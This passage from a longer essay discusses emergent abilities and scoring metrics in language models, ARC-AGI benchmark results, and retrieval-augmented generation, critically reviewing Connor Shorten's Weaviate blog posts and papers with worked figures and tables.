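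0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Accuracy on single digits has not quite doubled, but the reported score has risen from 3% to 59%. Halfway through that rise in accuracy, at p = 0.7, the score is still only 17%. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while its exact-match score barely changes, and then appear to learn arithmetic all at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models by scoring the same arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump became a smooth rise. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option in a multiple-choice question as most likely. They then produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any,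 by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

The last column of the table above shows roughly how much this explains. Accuracy per digit rises from 20% to 93%, which is far less dramatic than the rise from 0.8% to 80.4% for whole answers. But it still doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, after hardly changing just before. The estimate is crude, because a mistake in carrying affects neighboring digits, some of the sums have four digits, and GPT-3 processes numbers in chunks. Still, scoring doesn't seem to account for the whole jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) likewise found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring.

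Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues' approach of looking for a measure that improves early is the better one for forecasting what the next model will do. But the jump is real for someone adding up an invoice, who needs every digit to be right. Nostalgebraist also became less confident that progress was gradual. By the time the 2021 post appeared, early BIG-Bench results had shown sudden gains on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters, and Nostalgebraist added a note about them and no longer fully endorsed the post's claims.

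### What ARC-AGI shows about extrapolation

Gwern and Shorten both looked to François Chollet for a better test. Gwern wanted a test like Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to measure what standard benchmarks missed. In the COVID-19 survey, Shorten and colleagues recommended the paper that introduced it, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence in terms of prior knowledge, experience and how difficult it is to generalize to a task. By this definition, a system that needs enormous experience to succeed counts as less intelligent, so brute force training can raise its scores without making it more intelligent.

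Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorized answers don't help with the hidden puzzles, which use their own rules. Scale alone barely raised scores. Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a much later model, only 5%. OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training data.

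ARC's designers responded with harder versions. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments whose rules and goals the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted its figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

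The unqualified claim that deep learning struggles to extrapolate is therefore out of date, at least on the test recommended in Shorten and colleagues' own reading. Nostalgebraist's forecast that little would come of abstract reasoning in language models was also wrong. The scores don't show whether models learned to extrapolate or developers broadened the training until such puzzles were familiar. The second would be brute-force training across kinds of problem, which is close to what data augmentation might achieve, according to the hopes expressed in the 2021 survey. The distinction doesn't matter under the survey's definition of understanding, because a black-box test measures only the answers.

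According to the same ARC Prize figures, Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Nostalgebraist had warned in 2021 that when people tune the prompts, the test measures the people and the model together. Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, which shows how much the setup can still matter.

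## Adding search to language models

A language model can state a fact reliably only if the fact is in its parameters or its prompt. In the 2021 survey, Shorten and colleagues had already linked search to prompting, and expected a model to invent fewer facts if its prompt included retrieved documents. They also thought that "knowledge-intensive" benchmarks such as KILT, whose tasks depend on information in Wikipedia, tested meaning better than SuperGLUE did. Producing training data for such tasks took a lot of work. One team they cited worked for 23 hours to write 124 questions and answers about COVID-19.

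### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, has four steps.

1. Split the documents into passages and run each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Store each vector with its passage.
2. Turn the user's question into a vector in the same way and find the stored vectors nearest to it.
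3. Put the matching passages into the prompt with the question.
4. Have the language model write an answer based on them.

The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would score 24/25 = 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3), and 0 against one at (4, −3). Real vectors often have a thousand numbers or more. A vector database also builds an index to find near matches without checking every passage, although it sometimes misses a match.

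*Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the Rubin Observatory, built on Weaviate's database. The database stores each passage with its vector, web address and page number, so a search returns the source as well as the text. It can also combine vector search, which is better at matching paraphrases, with keyword search, which is better at matching exact names.

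### The case Shorten made in 2023

Shorten wrote these posts for the blog of Weaviate, which sells the kind of database that RAG needs, so they are partly marketing. In February 2023, *Generative Search is here* announced a feature that connected Weaviate's search to OpenAI's models, under the slogan "ChatGPT for your data". The sample query finds five articles about Italian food and has the model rewrite each as a Facebook ad.

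Shorten's January 2023 Weaviate blog post about searching podcast transcripts describes a problem with retrieval. Weaviate had just released a feature called ref2vec, and the word wasn't in the training data of the embedding model that Shorten mentioned. Fine-tuning on the podcast's first 30 episodes wouldn't have added it either. So retrieval doesn't completely solve the problem of keeping a language model up to date, because the embedding model can go out of date too. Keyword search helps because it can match words that weren't in any model's training data.

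The post also covers testing a search system, which requires sample queries and a list of the documents each one should find. The Weaviate users Shorten had spoken to usually wrote a small set by hand. Shorten described a "new breakthrough" in which a language model reads a document and writes a query that the document would answer. The 2021 survey had suggested that people might keep labeled data only for evaluation, but less than two years later Shorten was recommending that models write the evaluation data as well.

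Shorten and his Weaviate colleague Erika Cardenas made the broadest argument that June in *Large Language Models and Search* (2023). According to Plushcap's summary, they argued that retrieval lets a model reason about new data without further training, makes its information easier to update and attribute to a source, and reduces the number of parameters it needs. They also thought language models could improve search by writing better queries, reordering the results and condensing them.

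The argument about updating is the strongest, because replacing a document is much easier than retraining a model. The argument about parameters has some support, as retrieval improved question answering for models of all sizes and helped small ones most, according to slides from a 2026 University of Washington course. Attribution is less straightforward, because a passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer. Shorten appears to have come to this distinction later. Weaviate's notes for a July 2025 episode with the researcher Hailey Joren, written in the host's voice, credit her work with clarifying the difference between relevant and sufficient results.

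In 2021 Shorten had preferred further training to in-context learning, whereas this was an argument for supplying facts through the prompt. The two positions are compatible if training teaches the model a task and retrieval supplies the information, and Shorten later used both.

### Generative feedback loops

Ordinary RAG gives the user an answer and leaves the database unchanged. In *Generative Feedback Loops with LLMs for Vector Databases*, Shorten (2023) proposed also turning the answer into a vector and saving it in the database, so that later searches could find it.

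The example on the Weaviate blog uses Airbnb listings, which came with names, neighborhoods and prices but no descriptions. A language model, instructed not to make anything up, wrote the descriptions, and the program saved them. A customer could then search for somewhere "near a place to walk my dog". Next, the model wrote advertisements from the descriptions, including some for particular users such as Connor, who travels with a golden doodle, and Bob, a weightlifter who gets upset without a good gym.

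Shorten pointed out that one model copied the misspelling "Cental Park" from the listing, which suggested that it was following the retrieved text over its own knowledge. But other outputs in the same post include details missing from their source material. One description mentions a soaking tub, although the listing data has no field for bathroom fixtures. An ad written for Bob places a gym in the building, although the description it was meant to draw on doesn't mention one.

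Invented details do more harm in a feedback loop than in ordinary RAG. Once the program saves Bob's ad, the next person to search for a gym may find it, and the model answering that person will treat the gym as a retrieved fact. Asking the model not to make things up wasn't enough. A person or another program would have to check each output before it is saved.

Shorten also suggested feedback loops for AutoGPT, an early program that had a language model break a large task into smaller ones and work through them. The program could save its intermediate results for later steps, and people could read them to find where it had gone wrong. The idea has lasted, and by September 2026 Weaviate was publishing a guide to Engram, its memory system for AI agents. The company also markets feedback loops to customers for cleaning up data and personalizing content.

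### Getting a model to use a database

For a model to search by itself, it has to write queries that the database accepts. Shorten and Stoelinga (2023), in *Weaviate Gorilla Part 1 GraphQL APIs*, trained one to translate plain English into GraphQL, the query language that Weaviate used. They took 46 kinds of query and wrote a version of each for 50 made-up databases, which gave

46 × 50 = 2,300

training examples. Weaviate deprecated its GraphQL interface in October 2026, so a model trained this way has learned an outdated syntax. That is the problem with storing changeable information in parameters that Shorten and Cardenas had described three months before the Gorilla post.

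Shorten's next experiments used models without modifying them. In *StructuredRAG*, Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could answer in JSON, a strict text format that other software can read. They ran 24 experiments, testing two models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, on six tasks with two styles of prompt. Each experiment used 112 questions about short Wikipedia abstracts.

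The average success rate was 82.55%, with 93.4% for Gemini and 71.7% for Llama. Eleven experiments had no failures, but Llama failed every time on a task that required a list of sentences when given one of the two prompt styles. Many failures were trivial, such as opening with "Sure, I can help you with that!", which is enough to break the program reading the output. On another task, Llama succeeded only 25% of the time with the other prompt style. An automatic search for better wording found a prompt that worked every time, although the team had set aside only 16 examples for testing. These scores measure only the format, so a wrong answer in correct JSON counts as a success.

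Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2025) returned to database queries in *Querying Databases with Function Calling*. In function calling, the developer gives the model a description of a function, the model fills in the arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. To answer "How many menu items are priced under 20?", the model must choose the menu collection and set a price filter. Because the model chooses operations without writing them in a particular query language, a change of syntax no longer requires retraining it.

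They used GPT-4o to invent five businesses, each with three collections of data, and to write 63 queries for each business, or 315 in total. A model scored only if its query exactly matched the reference. The spread in the table below is the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst businesses.

| Model | Exact matches | Range across businesses | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3% | 71.9–83.1% | 11.2 |
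| GPT-4o mini | 73.7% | 68.8–75.0% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 67.8–76.6% | 8.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.2% | 65.6–73.4% | 7.8 |
| Command R+ | 59.4% | 50.0–71.2% | 21.2 |
| Command R7B | 39.1% | 35.9–43.8% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.1% | 23.4–57.8% | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 28.1–37.5% | 9.4 |

The models were good at picking the right collection, and the top four did so at least 93% of the time. They were worse at distinguishing a text filter from a search. All eight models are now old, and each had only one attempt, whereas current agents can see an error and try again.

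The paper makes one claim about scale, which is rare in Shorten's work. It reports a strong correlation between a model's size and how consistently it performs across businesses. The scores don't support this. The text gives GPT-4o a spread of 5.6 points, but that leaves out the business where it scored highest, and including it raises the spread to 8.8. GPT-4o mini and the small Command R7B both varied less. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied most, but it also skipped the function call on 54% of the queries. The larger models generally scored higher, but that doesn't show they were more consistent.

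Very little of what Shorten has said on the podcast about model progress is available in writing. Weaviate's notes for an October 2022 episode with Jonathan Frankle mention new estimates of what it costs to train GPT models of different sizes, but those came from Frankle's company, MosaicML. The notes for an October 2024 episode come closer to Shorten's own view, and attribute "far better results" to breaking tasks into several stages and calls to a model. On this view, some of the progress comes from the software around the model, which fits the experiments Shorten was running at the time.

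### Larger models and longer inputs

Retrieval would matter less if models contained more knowledge or could process every document. *IRPAPERS* (Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both points. The eight co-authors, all from Weaviate, collected 166 papers about search, totaling 3,230 pages, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 180 questions, each based on a single page. GPT-4.1 then answered the questions with different material in its prompt, and a language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

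| Text in the prompt | Share correct | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.16 | 173 |
| The highest-ranked wrong page | 0.39 | 1,304 |
| The top search result | 0.62 | 1,366 |
| The page behind the question | 0.74 | 1,294 |
| The top five search results | 0.82 | 6,022 |

GPT-4.1 clearly couldn't answer most of the questions on its own. A larger model might have learned more from these papers, since they are public, but it can't have learned from a company's private files or a document written after its training. Providing five pages also worked better than providing only the correct page, so the related pages must have helped. This is some support for longer inputs, at least up to 6,000 tokens.

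The whole collection is another matter. At 1,125 tokens a page, it comes to

3,230 × 1,125 ≈ 3.6 million tokens,

about 600 times as much as the five search results and more than a million-token model can accept. At the price the paper gives for GPT-4.1, $3 per million input tokens, reading all of it would cost about $10.90 per question, compared with less than two cents for five pages. Discounts for reusing the same text would narrow the gap. Shorten seems to care about this kind of cost. Weaviate's notes for a September 2024 episode complain that even an amazing answer "isn't that valuable if it costs, say $5".

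For smaller collections, long inputs are an alternative to search. About 45 of these papers would fit into a million tokens, so someone with a handful of papers could skip the database, though accuracy may suffer. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk, Morris cited a comparison in which performance dropped sharply at around 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text. That was one comparison, and other models may handle more. Newer designs such as state space models, the subject of a January 2025 Weaviate Podcast episode, need less computation to process long inputs, but according to the summary, whether they retain enough of the input is an open question.

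*IRPAPERS* didn't test long inputs against retrieval, and its questions suit search because each has its answer on a particular page. Counting how many of the 166 papers used GPT-3 would require looking at all of them, not just five search results. Weaviate's notes for a 2025 episode with the database researcher Matthew Russo describe one approach, which is to use the model inside the query. A filter called AI_WHERE has a model check records against a condition that the database has no column for. The model may still have to read every paper, but it can read them one at a time, without a very long prompt.

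Wei, Cao and colleagues argue in *MLP Memory* that retrieval also slows down answers and that the model integrates the retrieved text only shallowly. They train a small additional network to imitate a retriever, so the model needs no documents when it answers. This gives up much of what Shorten and Cardenas liked about retrieval, because there is no longer a document to replace when a fact changes or to cite when a user asks for a source.
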